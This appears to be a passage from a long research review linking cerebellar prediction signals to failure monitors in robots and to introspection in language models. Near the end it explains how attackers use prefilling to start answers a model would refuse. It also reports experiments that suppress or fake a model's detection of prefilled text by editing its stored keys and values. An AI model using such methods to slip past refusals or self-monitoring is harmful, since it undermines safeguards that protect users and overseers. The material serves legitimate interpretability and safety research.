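The fastigial neurons show the effect of a prediction but don't respond to the motor command, so the command must enter elsewhere. The anterior vermis, the front part of the cerebellum's midline, is a natural place to look because its Purkinje cells connect directly to the fastigial and vestibular nuclei. Zobeiri and Cullen (2024), in *Cerebellar Purkinje cells combine sensory and motor information*, recorded from 63 of these cells.

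As a group, the cells were more than 80% less sensitive to voluntary than to imposed head turns. In about 40% of them, the response reversed direction, so a cell might fire faster when an apparatus turned the monkey's head left but more slowly when the monkey turned its own head left. In the 31 cells tested with both kinds of motion at once, the response to the imposed motion was as strong as usual.

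Unlike the fastigial neurons, most of these cells responded to blocked movements. On fewer than 5% of trials, an electromagnetic clutch locked the monkey's head without warning just before the next target appeared, and the monkey pushed against it. About 80% of the cells changed their firing for a push in at least one direction, some firing more and others less. On average, the change began about 20 milliseconds before the push, or about 10 milliseconds by a second method of analysis. Zobeiri and Cullen conclude that the change came too early to be sensory feedback.

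The motor signal was also about the right size. The researchers added each cell's responses to an imposed turn and to a blocked attempt, and used the sum to predict its response to a voluntary turn. Across 34 cells, the sum accounted for 74% of the variation in response size and 88% of the variation in timing relative to the movement. This is the most direct evidence for the first premise, because the researchers measured the sensory signal, the motor signal and their combination in the same cells.

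Purkinje cells inhibit the neurons they connect to, so they should fire more to quieten a fastigial neuron during a voluntary turn, yet on average their response shrank. Zobeiri and Cullen examined whether differences among the cells could explain this. In simulations, cancelling the inner ear's signal took more than 200 Purkinje cells for each fastigial neuron if every cell's response shrank but kept its direction, and about 40 if half of the cells' responses reversed direction. Anatomical work suggests that 40 to 50 Purkinje cells connect to each fastigial neuron.

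A weighted sum of the activity of about 40 recorded cells also reproduced the average fastigial response to imposed turns, voluntary turns and blocked attempts to turn. The researchers chose the weights to fit that response, so the model shows that such a sum could produce it but not that the brain uses those weights.

The two calculations are in tension. If every Purkinje cell's response to a voluntary turn were exactly the sum of its responses to an imposed turn and a blocked attempt, any fixed weighted sum of the cells would follow the same rule. A fastigial neuron with no response to blocked attempts would then have to respond equally to voluntary and imposed turns, but real neurons of this kind respond differently to the two. The fitted model can avoid this result only because the cells depart somewhat from exact addition. A non-linear step, such as the gate that Laurens and Angelaki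 propose, would remove the conflict.

### No motor signal in the nodulus and uvula

The nodulus and uvula, at the rear of the cerebellum's midline, help determine which way is down. The otolith organs can't do this alone, because a backward tilt and a forward acceleration have the same effect on them. Only the tilt involves rotation, so the nodulus and uvula combine signals from the otolith organs with rotation signals from the semicircular canals. Many researchers assumed that this region also subtracted the expected effects of voluntary movement, but nobody had checked this in monkeys.

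Mildren and Cullen (2026), in *Ground-truth encoding of self-motion in the primate cerebellar nodulus and uvula*, trained two monkeys to slide their heads forwards and backwards on a nearly frictionless sled, and then moved the sled for them in the same way. In 95 Purkinje cells, the average sensitivity was 19.8 spikes per second for each metre per second squared of acceleration, whether the monkeys or the researchers moved the sled. Cells that were highly sensitive to imposed motion were also highly sensitive to voluntary motion, and the timing of each cell's response hardly changed.

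When the monkeys moved their heads while a second sled moved their whole bodies, 52 cells responded to the total motion of the head in space. When the researchers locked the head sled without warning, the monkeys pushed against it, but the firing of 60 cells stayed the same. The contrast with the other two regions is plain:

| | Voluntary compared with imposed motion | Both at once | Blocked attempt |
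|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior vermis | Over 80% weaker, often reversed | Full response to the imposed part only | Most cells respond |
| Fastigial nucleus, front part | About 70% weaker | Full response to the imposed part only | No response |
| Nodulus and uvula | Equal | Response to the total motion | No response |

Tilting gave the same result. In 47 cells, the response to nodding the head up or down was equally strong whether the monkey or the apparatus made the movement. While the head stayed tilted up, 38 cells fired at an average of 42.4 spikes per second after an imposed tilt and 44.4 after a voluntary one, but the difference was not significant. These are raw firing rates, so some of the agreement may reflect each cell's resting rate rather than its response to tilt. Earlier recordings from the fastigial nucleus, by contrast, found a weaker response when the monkey tilted its own head.

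The anterior vermis and the nodulus and uvula all receive signals from the inner ear and the neck, but Mildren and Cullen argue that only the anterior vermis also receives motor signals. It connects to fastigial cells that drive fast postural reflexes, which should stay inactive during voluntary movement. The nodulus and uvula connect mainly to fastigial cells involved in arousal, spatial memory and the automatic control of the body's organs. Blood pressure, for example, has to adjust when a person goes from lying to standing, whether they get up themselves or are lifted. Balance also depends on the nodulus and uvula, since damage to them makes the head and trunk sway and causes falls in all directions.

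Mildren and Cullen call this region's output a "ground truth", meaning a record of the head's motion and tilt that doesn't depend on what the animal intended. The brain could therefore check its predictions against it. An AI agent that monitors itself would need a comparable reference that its own predictions can't alter.

The phrase is somewhat stronger than the recordings support. The record is still an estimate, subject to errors from the inner ear and from the calculation that separates tilt from acceleration. The study also did not trace the signal to a place where the brain compares it with a prediction. And because the researchers selected cells that responded to imposed motion, they could have missed cells that respond only to motor commands.

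### What the result means for the Kalman-filter account

Laurens and Angelaki's model tracks four quantities: the head's rotation speed, its tilt, its straight-line acceleration, and how far the canal signal has faded. An unexpected otolith signal feeds almost entirely into the acceleration estimate, with a gain of 0.99. A small part also accumulates as tilt, which reproduces the false sense of tilting people feel during a long, steady acceleration. During a voluntary movement, the differences between expected and actual signals are close to zero, and so are the corrections based on them.

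Laurens and Angelaki suggested that cells in the nodulus and uvula carry these corrections and predicted that the cells would go quiet during voluntary movement. Laurens's 2022 paper *The otolith vermis* goes further and proposes that the region itself predicts the otolith signals and sends out the prediction errors. The cells Mildren and Cullen studied responded to voluntary movement at full strength, which contradicts both proposals.

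The contradiction is sharpest for straight-line motion, because Laurens and Angelaki described no alternative for the cells that respond to it. For tilt, they had allowed for a second version in which the brain adds the prediction and the correction together before it works out the tilt. Cells that carry this sum would respond identically to voluntary and imposed tilts, as the recorded cells did. They wrote in 2017 that recordings during voluntary movement would show which of the two versions was correct.

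Mildren and Cullen conclude that their results overturn a core part of the model. They show that these cells don't carry the residual, but a Kalman filter also produces a final estimate of motion. That estimate should be equally accurate for voluntary and imposed movements, and should include both when they happen together. It would nearly vanish when an attempted movement is blocked, because with a sensor reading of zero and a gain of 0.99, only 1% of the predicted motion would be left. A cell that carried this estimate would therefore respond much like the ones Mildren and Cullen recorded.

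Timing could distinguish the two. In a real brain, the prediction should be available before the sensory feedback arrives, so a cell that carried the final estimate might respond briefly at the start of a blocked attempt. Mildren and Cullen compared the 50 milliseconds before and after the push began and found no change. This favours their view that the cells receive no motor signal, but does not rule out a very small or very short one.

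The recordings also leave out one of a Purkinje cell's two kinds of output. Mildren and Cullen analysed the steady stream of simple spikes but not the much rarer complex spikes, which climbing fibres trigger, so prediction errors could still reach the nodulus and uvula through those fibres. Zobeiri and Cullen note that nobody has yet studied complex spikes in the part of the anterior vermis that responds to head motion.

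### Conflicting recordings from rats

Mildren and Cullen know of only one earlier study that recorded from Purkinje cells in this region during voluntary movement. In that study, Dugué and colleagues (2017) found that the cells of rats did respond differently to voluntary and imposed motion. Mildren and Cullen give three possible reasons for the disagreement. First, the rats' own head movements contained much faster components than the imposed ones, and a neuron's sensitivity can change with the speed of a movement. Second, cells in this region respond to signals from the neck, which voluntary head movements stretch but the apparatus hardly did, because it rotated the whole rat. Third, rats have eyes on the sides of their heads and walk on four legs, so they may process head motion differently.

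The first two points are good reasons to doubt that the rat recordings reveal a motor signal, because the monkey experiments matched both the speed of the movements and the stretch of the neck. But they are still after-the-fact explanations. Repeating the rat experiment with matched movements and adding blocked attempts to move would show whether the rat and monkey results differ because of the method or the species.

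### Theories that need no efference copy

Some theories, including active inference, hold that the brain doesn't need a copy of its motor commands. Adams, Shipp and Friston have applied active inference to the motor system, and *Predictive Processing in Cognitive Robotics* (Ciria, Schillaci and colleagues, 2021) explains how it replaces commands with predictions. To reach for a cup, the brain predicts how the arm will feel as it reaches. The arm hasn't moved yet, so the prediction is wrong, and reflexes in the spinal cord remove the error by moving the arm. The outgoing signal is already a prediction of what the body will sense, so there is no separate command to copy and translate.

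For this to work, the brain must give the prediction more weight than the evidence that the arm is still at rest. In active inference, this weight is the signal's precision, the inverse of its variance, so a signal with half the variance gets twice the weight. This weighting resembles the gain in a Kalman filter, except that the brain can also adjust it to suit the task.

Anatol Feldman's theory of referent control doesn't require an efference copy either. In this theory, the brain moves the body by shifting the posture that reflexes act to maintain. The muscles respond to the difference between that posture and the actual one, so the nervous system doesn't have to keep a record of the commands it sent them.

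*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) uses simulations to test whether an agent can manage without a record of its own actions. It compares two kinds of agent that learn to navigate a simple grid. One kind knows which actions it has taken, while the other has to infer from its observations which sequence of actions it has been following before it can plan the next step. In two navigation tasks, the agents that did not know their own actions performed about as well as those that did.

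This makes it harder to claim that every competent agent must have an efference copy. But the agents without one still had a forward model, which they learned from experience and used to predict the result of each action. They lacked only certainty about which action they had taken. That certainty matters for detecting a push, because an agent that has to infer its own action from what it observes could mistake a push for a step it chose to take. Moving on a small grid also has little in common with falling, where the body has to respond before much evidence has arrived.

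If the brain uses an efference copy, some cells should respond to an attempted movement before any feedback arrives, and that response should help to explain why voluntary motion has less effect. In recordings from monkeys, cells in the anterior vermis meet both conditions. This counts against the strong claim that the brain has no information about its own motor output. The nodulus and uvula lack a motor signal, but this is consistent with an efference copy, which needs to reach only the regions that use it.

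The early signal in the anterior vermis could be something other than a copy of a command to the muscles. It might be a prediction of how the turn should feel, as in active inference, or a signal related to a shift in the defended posture, as in referent control. Either would begin before the movement and would occur when a clutch locks the head. Varying the load while the monkey makes the same turn could help distinguish a sensory prediction from a copy of the muscle command. The copy should grow with the load, while a prediction of how the neck should feel at each position should change much less. The load experiment recorded from the fastigial and vestibular nuclei, so it did not test this in the anterior vermis.

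The turntable experiments rule out one simple version of active inference, in which the brain merely gives all signals of head motion less weight during a voluntary movement. If that were so, motion imposed at the same moment should have less effect too, but it had its full effect in the fastigial nucleus and the anterior vermis. The results are consistent with a version in which the brain predicts the particular rotation it is about to cause, but that version is hard to distinguish from a forward model.

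In referent control, a head that lags behind the shifting reference should produce a signal in the opposite direction to its motion. Plain subtraction based on an efference copy also predicts a signal in that direction. In the load experiment, the fastigial neurons instead responded to the full motion of the head, so either theory would need to add something like a gate.

The dispute matters less for the argument from posture to AI than for neuroscience, because the argument requires only a signal that comes from the agent's own motor system, is available before the feedback, and changes how the agent treats that feedback. The anterior vermis provides such a signal under any of these interpretations, which supports the first premise for the pathway to the postural reflexes. The premise is too broad if it covers the whole cerebellum, since the nodulus and uvula appear to estimate the head's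 orientation from the senses alone.

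## Robots that check predicted against observed results

The third premise of the argument from posture is that learned agents have the parts of a comparator, or that engineers can add them. The fourth is that the residual tracks the failures that matter. Both are easier to test in robots than in animals, because engineers can remove a forward model, or give it the wrong actions, and count how many more failures the robot misses.

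### Acting without feedback

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a robot policy whose action chunks each contain 50 actions and last five seconds. If an object slips in the gripper after 1.5 seconds, the policy gets no new image for another 3.5 seconds, and the remaining actions are still those planned for a firm grip. Any measure of the policy's confidence was taken before the slip, so it may remain high.

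*Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how carrying out longer chunks of planned actions affects success on LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. A policy called π0 succeeded 93% of the time when the robot carried out ten of its 50 planned actions before planning again, but 76% of the time when it carried out all 50. For a related policy, π0.5, success fell from 87% to 57%.

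Replanning at every step isn't a reliable solution. In *CereVLA* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), switching π0.5 from planning every five steps to planning at every step lowered its success rate on one group of LIBERO tasks from 92% to 69.5%. With a smaller policy and a different group of tasks, the same change raised the success rate from 68% to 79.5%. Chunks help keep a movement coherent, and constant replanning may break it up. Ideally, a robot would finish a chunk that is going well and abandon one that isn't, but it needs a way to tell which is which.

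### From a camera image to an alarm

CheckVLA adds a comparator that runs while the robot carries out a chunk:

1. Encode the image. A pretrained network turns each camera image into features, a list of numbers that summarises the scene. This encoder is frozen, which means that its weights never change, and it is separate from the policy.
2. Predict. A separately trained world model takes the latest features, the actions the robot is still committed to, and a forecast of the robot's own joint positions. It predicts the features for up to eight steps, or 0.8 seconds.
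3. Start again. Each new image replaces the predicted features as the starting point, so errors don't build up over the chunk. The comparator normally uses a forecast from just one step earlier, and falls back on longer forecasts when an image is late or missing.
4. Compare. The monitor measures the distance between predicted and observed features. It subtracts the average distance found in successful runs and divides by the usual spread.
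5. Judge the pattern. A small network called the risk head reads the last 32 of these standardised distances, along with some timing information and a brief record of progress. It outputs a risk between 0 and 1.
6. Respond. If the risk crosses a threshold, the policy plans again from the current image. The robot continues with the old actions for the 0.3 seconds this takes, then switches to the new ones. The further the risk is above the threshold, the less the new plan has to resemble the old one.

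Liu and colleagues give the example of an object that slips at step 15. The alarm comes at step 20 and the robot begins new actions at step 23, whereas an unmonitored robot would follow the old plan until step 50.

The committed actions serve as the efference copy, and the standardised distance resembles the scaled residual in the leaning example. The distance has no direction, so, like the neural signal in the monkeys with a load on their heads, it can show that a prediction has failed but not how to correct it. The policy has to work out the correction from the new image.

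The risk head also weakens CheckVLA as a test of the fourth premise. Contact between objects, a blocked view and sensor noise all produce large residuals in runs that go on to succeed. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the risk head on 1,800 successful runs, 900 natural failures and 900 runs they deliberately disturbed. The network needed examples of failure to learn which residuals should raise the alarm.

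### What the copy of the action adds

Liu and colleagues tested the system in RoboCasa365, a simulator of household kitchens. In 1,080 runs, they pushed objects or the robot's base, briefly displaced the robot's joints, or moved an object. They counted an alarm as timely if it came after the disturbance began but early enough for the new actions to start while at least one of the tested repairs could still save the task. They set every detector to raise a false alarm in about 5% of successful runs.

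| Detector | Timely alarms |
|---|---|
| Full CheckVLA | 77.9% |
| Latest score only, without the recent history | 66.1% |
| World model trained without actions | 48.6% |
| World model trained with shuffled actions | 37.9% |
| Best check of the policy alone, made when it commits to a chunk | 68.6% |

Removing the action input, the nearest equivalent to removing the efference copy, lowered performance by 29 percentage points. This is the best evidence in these experiments for the third premise. Engineers can supply the missing parts, and the copy of the action improves performance. The monitor alone adds only about 6% to the running time.

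The advantage over methods with no forward model is smaller. The best of these, a classifier that uses the policy's internal features, detected 68.6% of the disturbances. Rerunning it on every new image raised this to 73.1% but required about 382 extra passes through the policy in each run.

*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* warns that a plausible forecast does not show that a model follows the robot's actions faithfully. Liu and colleagues checked this by running different actions from the same starting state and testing whether each forecast was closer to the outcome of its own action than to the outcome of the other. The world model matched forecasts to outcomes correctly in 79.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. In the other fifth, the residuals did not favour the right pairing. This is a milder form of the problem in *Action-Consequence Alignment*, where a mismatched action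 lowered the prediction error.

Better detection led to more completed tasks, though much of the improvement came from other parts of the system. A robot that replanned on a fixed schedule completed 27.6% of the standard tasks. Replanning when the alarm went off, with about the same number of policy calls, raised this to 31.5%. Adjusting how much of the old plan to keep and adding a memory of finished steps raised it to 36.1%. The comparator's timing therefore accounts for 3.9 of the 8.5 percentage points gained.

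Delay limits a robot's corrections much as it limits a standing person's. In the disturbed runs, the robot succeeded 55.8% of the time when new actions were available immediately, 47.6% with the usual 0.3-second delay, and 31.4% with a one-second delay. The one-second delay was slightly worse than ignoring the alarm until the next chunk, which gave 34%.

Runs without an added disturbance test the fourth premise more directly. At a decision point chosen in advance, the monitor rated 34% of these runs as high-risk, and they included about 65% of the failures. More than half of the high-risk runs succeeded without any intervention. The risk score is clearly related to failure, but it is far from a complete record of what goes wrong.

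Liu and colleagues also had annotators examine 140 of the disturbed runs that still failed with the full system. The annotators attributed 31% to a late or missed alarm and 19% to a world model that could not interpret a hidden object or a contact. In another 14%, the policy had misunderstood the task or chosen a bad action. A correct alarm would not have helped in those runs, because it can only prompt the same policy to plan again.

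### Setting one threshold for a whole task

False alarms add up over many readings, as in the leaning example, and an average run in these tests lasts 390 steps. CheckVLA therefore uses a method called conformal prediction to limit the chance of any false alarm during a run.

The researchers set the alarm threshold using successful runs that were not used to train the monitor. For each run, they record the highest risk it reached, measured relative to the typical risk and spread at each step. They then set the threshold so that few of these peaks lie above it. With 400 runs and a 5% target for false alarms, the threshold is the 381st-lowest peak, which leaves 19 above it. If a new successful run is just like the other 400, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined order. The top 20 places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 20 in 401,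 just under 5%.

The threshold in the leaning example assumes that errors follow a bell curve, whereas this one assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In practice, new runs must come from the same mixture of tasks, scenes and equipment as the calibration runs, and the monitor must stay the same. A moved camera or an unfamiliar kitchen can break this assumption.

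CheckVLA's false-alarm rate was 4.8% on ordinary successful runs and 6.5% when there were harmless changes such as camera jitter or a briefly blocked view. The reported shares for the undisturbed runs described above imply that about 24% of the successful ones were above the threshold at the decision point. Those runs came from tasks and scenes that the researchers had kept out of the monitor's training, and may have been harder than the calibration runs.

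The guarantee covers only the first alarm in a run that would have succeeded. It does not ensure that a repair will be safe or that the monitor will catch a failure, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would also meet the guarantee.

### One model for the action and the forecast

CheckVLA keeps its world model separate from its policy, whereas *When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a world action model, a single network that produces both a sequence of actions and a prediction of what the camera will record. The plan therefore includes its expected sensory result, somewhat as in active inference.

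A second, smaller network checks the plan as the robot carries it out. It takes the latest real image, the predicted images from shortly before and after that moment, the next actions and the instruction, and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence is below 0.5, the robot plans again. Wang and colleagues trained this verifier on good stretches of action from demonstrations and successful runs, and on bad ones from failed runs and from demonstrations they had spoiled by swapping actions or reversing the gripper command.

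The researchers also tried a plain comparator, which planned again when the predicted and observed images differed too much. They tested each method on 50 simulated tasks with randomised scenes, 100 times per task:

| When the robot plans again | Success |
|---|---|
| When the learned verifier has low confidence | 88.2% |
| When predicted and observed features differ | 85.4% |
| When predicted and observed pixels differ | 85.1% |
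| Only after all 64 actions | 87.4% |

Robots that acted on the plain difference between predicted and observed results did slightly worse than robots that never checked. Wang and colleagues explain that a harmless change can look large in an image, while a small shift in an object's position can ruin a grasp. This counts against the strongest version of the fourth premise, that any large difference indicates a failure that matters.

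The learned verifier's lead of 0.8 points over no checking could be due to chance, although the lead was 1.4 points in scenes without randomisation. The benefit was larger on a real two-armed robot, where the verifier raised average success across six tasks by about 13% compared with always carrying out 64 actions, and added only 2.3 seconds to the average completion time. Because the verifier uses the forecast, the image, the actions and the instruction together, these results don't show how much of the benefit comes from comparing the forecast with reality.

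### Forecasts made before the robot acts

Kim and colleagues' system checks, before the robot moves, whether the predicted result leaves the task achievable. They argue that agreement between predicted and observed results is the wrong test, because the two can agree even when the robot fails, as when a good world model correctly predicts a missed grasp.

For each additional action in a chunk, the system predicts the internal features from which the policy chooses its actions. It also estimates the probability that success remains possible, given that it was possible one action earlier. Multiplying these estimates gives a score for the sequence up to that action. For example, with estimates of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60 for three actions, the score falls from 0.99 to 0.97 and then to 0.58. The system adjusts the score for length, and the robot carries out the actions up to the point where the adjusted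 score first drops below a threshold.

A failed run doesn't show which action caused the failure. During training, the researchers therefore lowered the combined score of each failed run and added a term that favoured attributing the failure to a few actions. With π0, the system succeeded on 94.3% of the LIBERO tasks with 12.3 policy calls per run, compared with 92.1% and 34.6 calls for a robot that planned every five steps. AutoHorizon, a method that chooses the length of a chunk from the policy's internal attention patterns without a forecast, had almost the same success rate, 94.1%, with 10.6 calls.

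Forecasting in the policy's own features keeps the information that the policy uses to act, but it probably also misses whatever the policy misses. CheckVLA uses a separate encoder, which gives it a better chance of detecting those things. Kim and colleagues' system checks in advance, so it cannot respond to a push until the robot reaches the end of the chosen sequence.

CereVLA cites the cerebellum as its inspiration, but it doesn't contain a comparator either. A large policy plans the movement, and a small network proposes a correction to each action. Zeng and colleagues call this correction a residual, which is a different use of the word. Before the robot acts, a world model forecasts the results of the original and corrected actions. The system drops the correction if the original action has the better forecast for the next step, a second classifier predicts harm over five steps, and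 the two forecasts differ by enough to matter.

Comparing two forecasts has the advantage that shared errors cancel. If the world model overestimates progress by one centimetre for both actions, the comparison is still correct. Comparing either forecast with an observation would show the full error. But comparing forecasts, like any check made before the movement, doesn't test the world model itself.

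In a test where a small physical arm had to put an orange in a basket, the original policy succeeded in 23 of 40 trials. It succeeded in 33 with corrections, and in 36 when the forecasts decided which corrections to use. Zeng and colleagues ran the three sets of trials in separate batches, so the three extra successes with the forecasts could easily be chance.

### Warnings without a forward model

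A monitor can also look for signs that a robot may fail without predicting the scene. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a system that combines two such signs.

The first sign is an unfamiliar observation. FIPER contains a fixed network with random weights and a second network trained to copy its outputs on observations from successful runs. Their outputs match on familiar observations and tend to differ on new ones. The second sign is uncertainty about which action to take. The policy generates many possible action chunks for the same observation, and FIPER measures their entropy, which is high when the actions are scattered and fairly low when they fall into a few clear groups. Variance would be misleading here because it can also be high when a good policy may pass an obstacle on either side.

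FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are high over a short period. It needs no examples of failure, but it has no efference copy or residual. If someone pushed the robot into a familiar position from which the policy continued confidently, neither score would rise.

FIPER's thresholds also show how easily a conformal guarantee can stop applying. Römer and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms for two kinds of threshold, provided that the successful runs are independent and come from the same distribution. With one of these, FIPER caught 72% of failures but interrupted 16% of successes, above the target of at most 10%. The test scenes deliberately included objects and positions that differed from those in the calibration runs. The main results use a third kind, which the proof doesn't cover. It caught 91% of failures but interrupted 35% of successes.

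### A clock with no sensors

Römer and colleagues report two measures of performance. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures the monitor flags and the share of successes it does not flag. Time-weighted accuracy gives less credit for late alarms, so a failure flagged 30% of the way through the available time counts as 0.7.

Li, Fan and colleagues (*EgoOddball*, 2026) tested whether a monitor could score well on these measures without observing the robot. They took FIPER's published code and data and replaced its scores with a clock that counted the steps since the run began. They calibrated the clock the same way as FIPER.

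Elapsed time alone can distinguish failed runs from successful ones, because successful runs usually stop when the robot finishes the task, while failed runs continue towards a time limit. In one set of runs with a real robot pushing a chair, successes ended after 12 to 24 steps and failures after 40 to 84. An alarm at step 30 would have separated them perfectly, but it would not have shown what went wrong.

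| Task | FIPER, balanced accuracy | Clock, balanced accuracy | FIPER, time-weighted | Clock, time-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| PushT (pushing a T-shaped block) | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.498 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 |

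The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks. On PushT, both caught nearly every failure, but the clock raised no false alarm in 94% of successful runs, compared with 44% for FIPER. On time-weighted accuracy, the clock never did significantly better than FIPER and was clearly worse on the stacking and pretzel tasks.

Time-weighting reduces the problem but does not remove it. Li and colleagues found that a fixed alarm time, chosen with hindsight, still beat FIPER's time-weighted score on stacking (0.646 to 0.617) and PushT (0.570 to 0.554).

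They also give a formula for the highest balanced accuracy any clock could reach. The limit is (1 + D) / 2, where D is the largest amount, at any step, by which the share of successful runs that have ended exceeds the share of failed runs that have ended. In the sorting task D is 0.517, so the limit is about 0.76. The limit was at least that high in 21 of the 25 published sets of robot runs they examined.

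A fairer test compares only runs that are still going at the same moment. A detector that used only elapsed time would give all these runs the same score, so its balanced accuracy would be exactly 0.5. A quarter of the way through the available time, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.547 on sorting and 0.601 on stacking, both better than chance. On PushT it was 0.533, not distinguishable from chance. FIPER detects something besides elapsed time on some tasks, but much less than its balanced accuracy over full runs suggests.

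To isolate the cause, Li and colleagues collected 816 new simulated runs with a different robot policy and changed only the stopping rule. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 when every run continued for a fixed time and 0.965 when the same runs stopped at success. They acknowledge that the set-up nearly guarantees this result, because every failed run lasted until the time limit.

### A residual under the same test

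Li and colleagues also built a monitor that uses a forward model. Five small networks predict how the robot's joints and gripper will move in the next step from their current state and the action. The monitor squares the scaled residual described in the leaning example and summarises the squared values over the last ten steps.

The researchers tested whether adding this residual to the task, the elapsed time and the robot's motion improved predictions of eventual failure. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen failure would get a higher score than a randomly chosen success. In 640 simulated runs, adding the residual raised this chance by about 0.01, half the 0.02 they had set in advance as a useful improvement. When they compared runs from the same starting set-up at similar times, the chance was 0.609 for the residual and 0.641 for elapsed time.

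Other data were more favourable. The gain with the second policy was 0.036, but it came mainly from two of the four tasks, and it was no longer clearly above zero when the researchers left out the first 10% of each run. In an exploratory analysis of another set of robot runs, the residual did better than elapsed time (0.650 versus 0.581).

This forward model predicts only the robot's own body. If a gripper misses a cup and closes beside it, the arm may still move exactly as predicted and leave almost no residual. In balance, the outcome that matters is the body's position, but a robot's task usually depends on an object, and a comparator that ignores the object can miss the failure. The weak result is therefore poor evidence about monitors like CheckVLA, which predict features of the whole scene.

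The audit does not establish whether any of the monitors it examined gives a useful early warning. Its scores predict how a run will end, but Li and colleagues had no record of when each failure began. No robot acted on the alarms, so the audit also cannot show whether intervening would have helped. An alarm might come too late for a repair, or the repair might spoil a run that would have succeeded.

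CheckVLA's experiments address both questions, though only in simulation. An alarm that only waits for the time limit would not count as timely, and the comparison with a fixed replanning schedule measures the benefit of intervening. The risk head receives timing information, so it could still rely partly on that. But timing alone is unlikely to explain the full system's timely-alarm rate of 77.9%, because the version with shuffled actions has the same design and reached only 37.9%.

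## Language models that compare intention with output

In the robots described so far, engineers added the comparator. Nobody designs one into a language model, but training might produce something with the same function. A model might compare what it was going to write with what appears as its output. A model that acts as an agent might also compare the result it expects from an action with the actual result, such as the text a computer terminal prints after a command. A model can be good at one of these comparisons and bad at the other, just as a person can say exactly what they meant to say and still misjudge how the listener will react.

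### How a model's output returns to it

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it reads, it computes layers of numbers called activations, then uses the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. A separate sampling routine draws one token from these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then reads that token like any other input. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) describes a model's writing as essentially a continuation of the text it has read, since the same parameters handle reading and writing.

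A language model receives its own earlier words through the same channel as the user's words. Markers in the text label each speaker's turn, but anyone who controls the text can write words into the model's turn, which is called prefilling. Attackers use prefilling to begin an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give, and safety researchers use it to test how a model continues from a bad start.

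A prefilled word is like a push that moves a body the same way a voluntary lean would. The text is the same whoever wrote it, so the model cannot distinguish a prefilled word from its own by looking at the word alone. It might be able to distinguish them using the style of a longer passage, or activations it computed before the word appeared.

A language model's activations before a token is sampled can't contain an exact efference copy, because the network computes only the probabilities and a sampling routine outside it picks the token. The activations can store a plan or an expectation, but the chosen token enters the network only as input for the next step. If someone prefills the word the model was about to produce, comparing the plan with the text will reveal no mismatch.

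### A word put in the model's mouth

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models use a stored plan to recognise their own words. The main subject was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The model read a sentence and had to say the word that came to mind. Lindsey forced the answer to be a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had said it on purpose or by accident. The model usually answered that it was an accident.

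That answer alone doesn't show that the model stored a plan. The model could have reread the sentence, worked out what it would have produced, and found "bread" unlikely. Lindsey therefore changed the activations from before the forced word without changing the text, using a method called concept injection. He recorded the model's activations when it was about to write about bread and subtracted its activations in a comparison case, which gave a vector (a list of numbers) representing bread. He then added this vector to the activations at the tokens of the sentence and asked the same question.

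With the vector in place, the model more often accepted the word as its own. In one case it made up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind, then called the reason strange.

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentence and word, and added three controls:

- Injecting the vector for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so the result did not come from just any disturbance.
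- Injecting the matching vector after the forced word, at the tokens of the question, did not have a similar effect either. The concept had to be there before the word.
- Lindsey also measured whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to check that the injection had not simply overwritten what it had read.

Claude Opus 4.1 and its predecessor Opus 4 showed the largest effect, and many older Claude models showed a smaller one.

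The experiment shows that the model's verdict depends partly on whether activations from before the word match it. It is less clear whether these activations are an intention. Because Lindsey added the vector at the sentence, the model may have stored a plan to say "bread", or only an association between the sentence and bread. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between rereading the raw text and using a finished plan.

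Lindsey suggests that attention heads, the parts of a model that bring information forward from earlier tokens, make the comparison, though the experiment did not identify any particular heads. The injection worked best slightly more than halfway through the model's layers. In another of Lindsey's experiments, where the model had to notice and name an injected concept, the best layer was about two-thirds of the way through, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

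### Swapping the stored keys and values

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) intervened in the store that connects earlier tokens with later ones. They used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta.

In each layer, an attention head computes two vectors for every token, a key that works like a label and a value that holds the information to pass on. For a later token, the head also computes a query q. It gives each earlier token a weight proportional to exp(q · k / √d), where k is that token's key and d is the number of entries in q and k. It then adds up the values using these weights. When the model is about to judge an answer, the head can therefore draw information from the tokens of the question.

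The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them. Researchers can replace part of this store without changing the text.

G. and Lindsey wrote eight pairs of prompts on subjects such as food, sport and philosophers. One prompt in each pair left the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting"), while the other named it ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). Llama had to answer and then report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. The researchers swapped the keys and values at the user's tokens in two ways.

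To produce a false detection, the researchers let the model answer the open prompt freely. It correctly reported that nobody had prefilled the answer. When they replaced the stored keys and values for the open prompt with those for the haggis prompt, the model reported a prefill, although it had written every word itself. This worked in all eight subjects for at least one timing of the swap, and in five of the eight with the earliest timing.

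To suppress a true detection, they prefilled the answer to the open prompt with a few words about haggis. They ran this test on the five subjects in which short prefills reliably triggered detection. Without a swap, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When the researchers swapped in the keys and values from the haggis prompt, the probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

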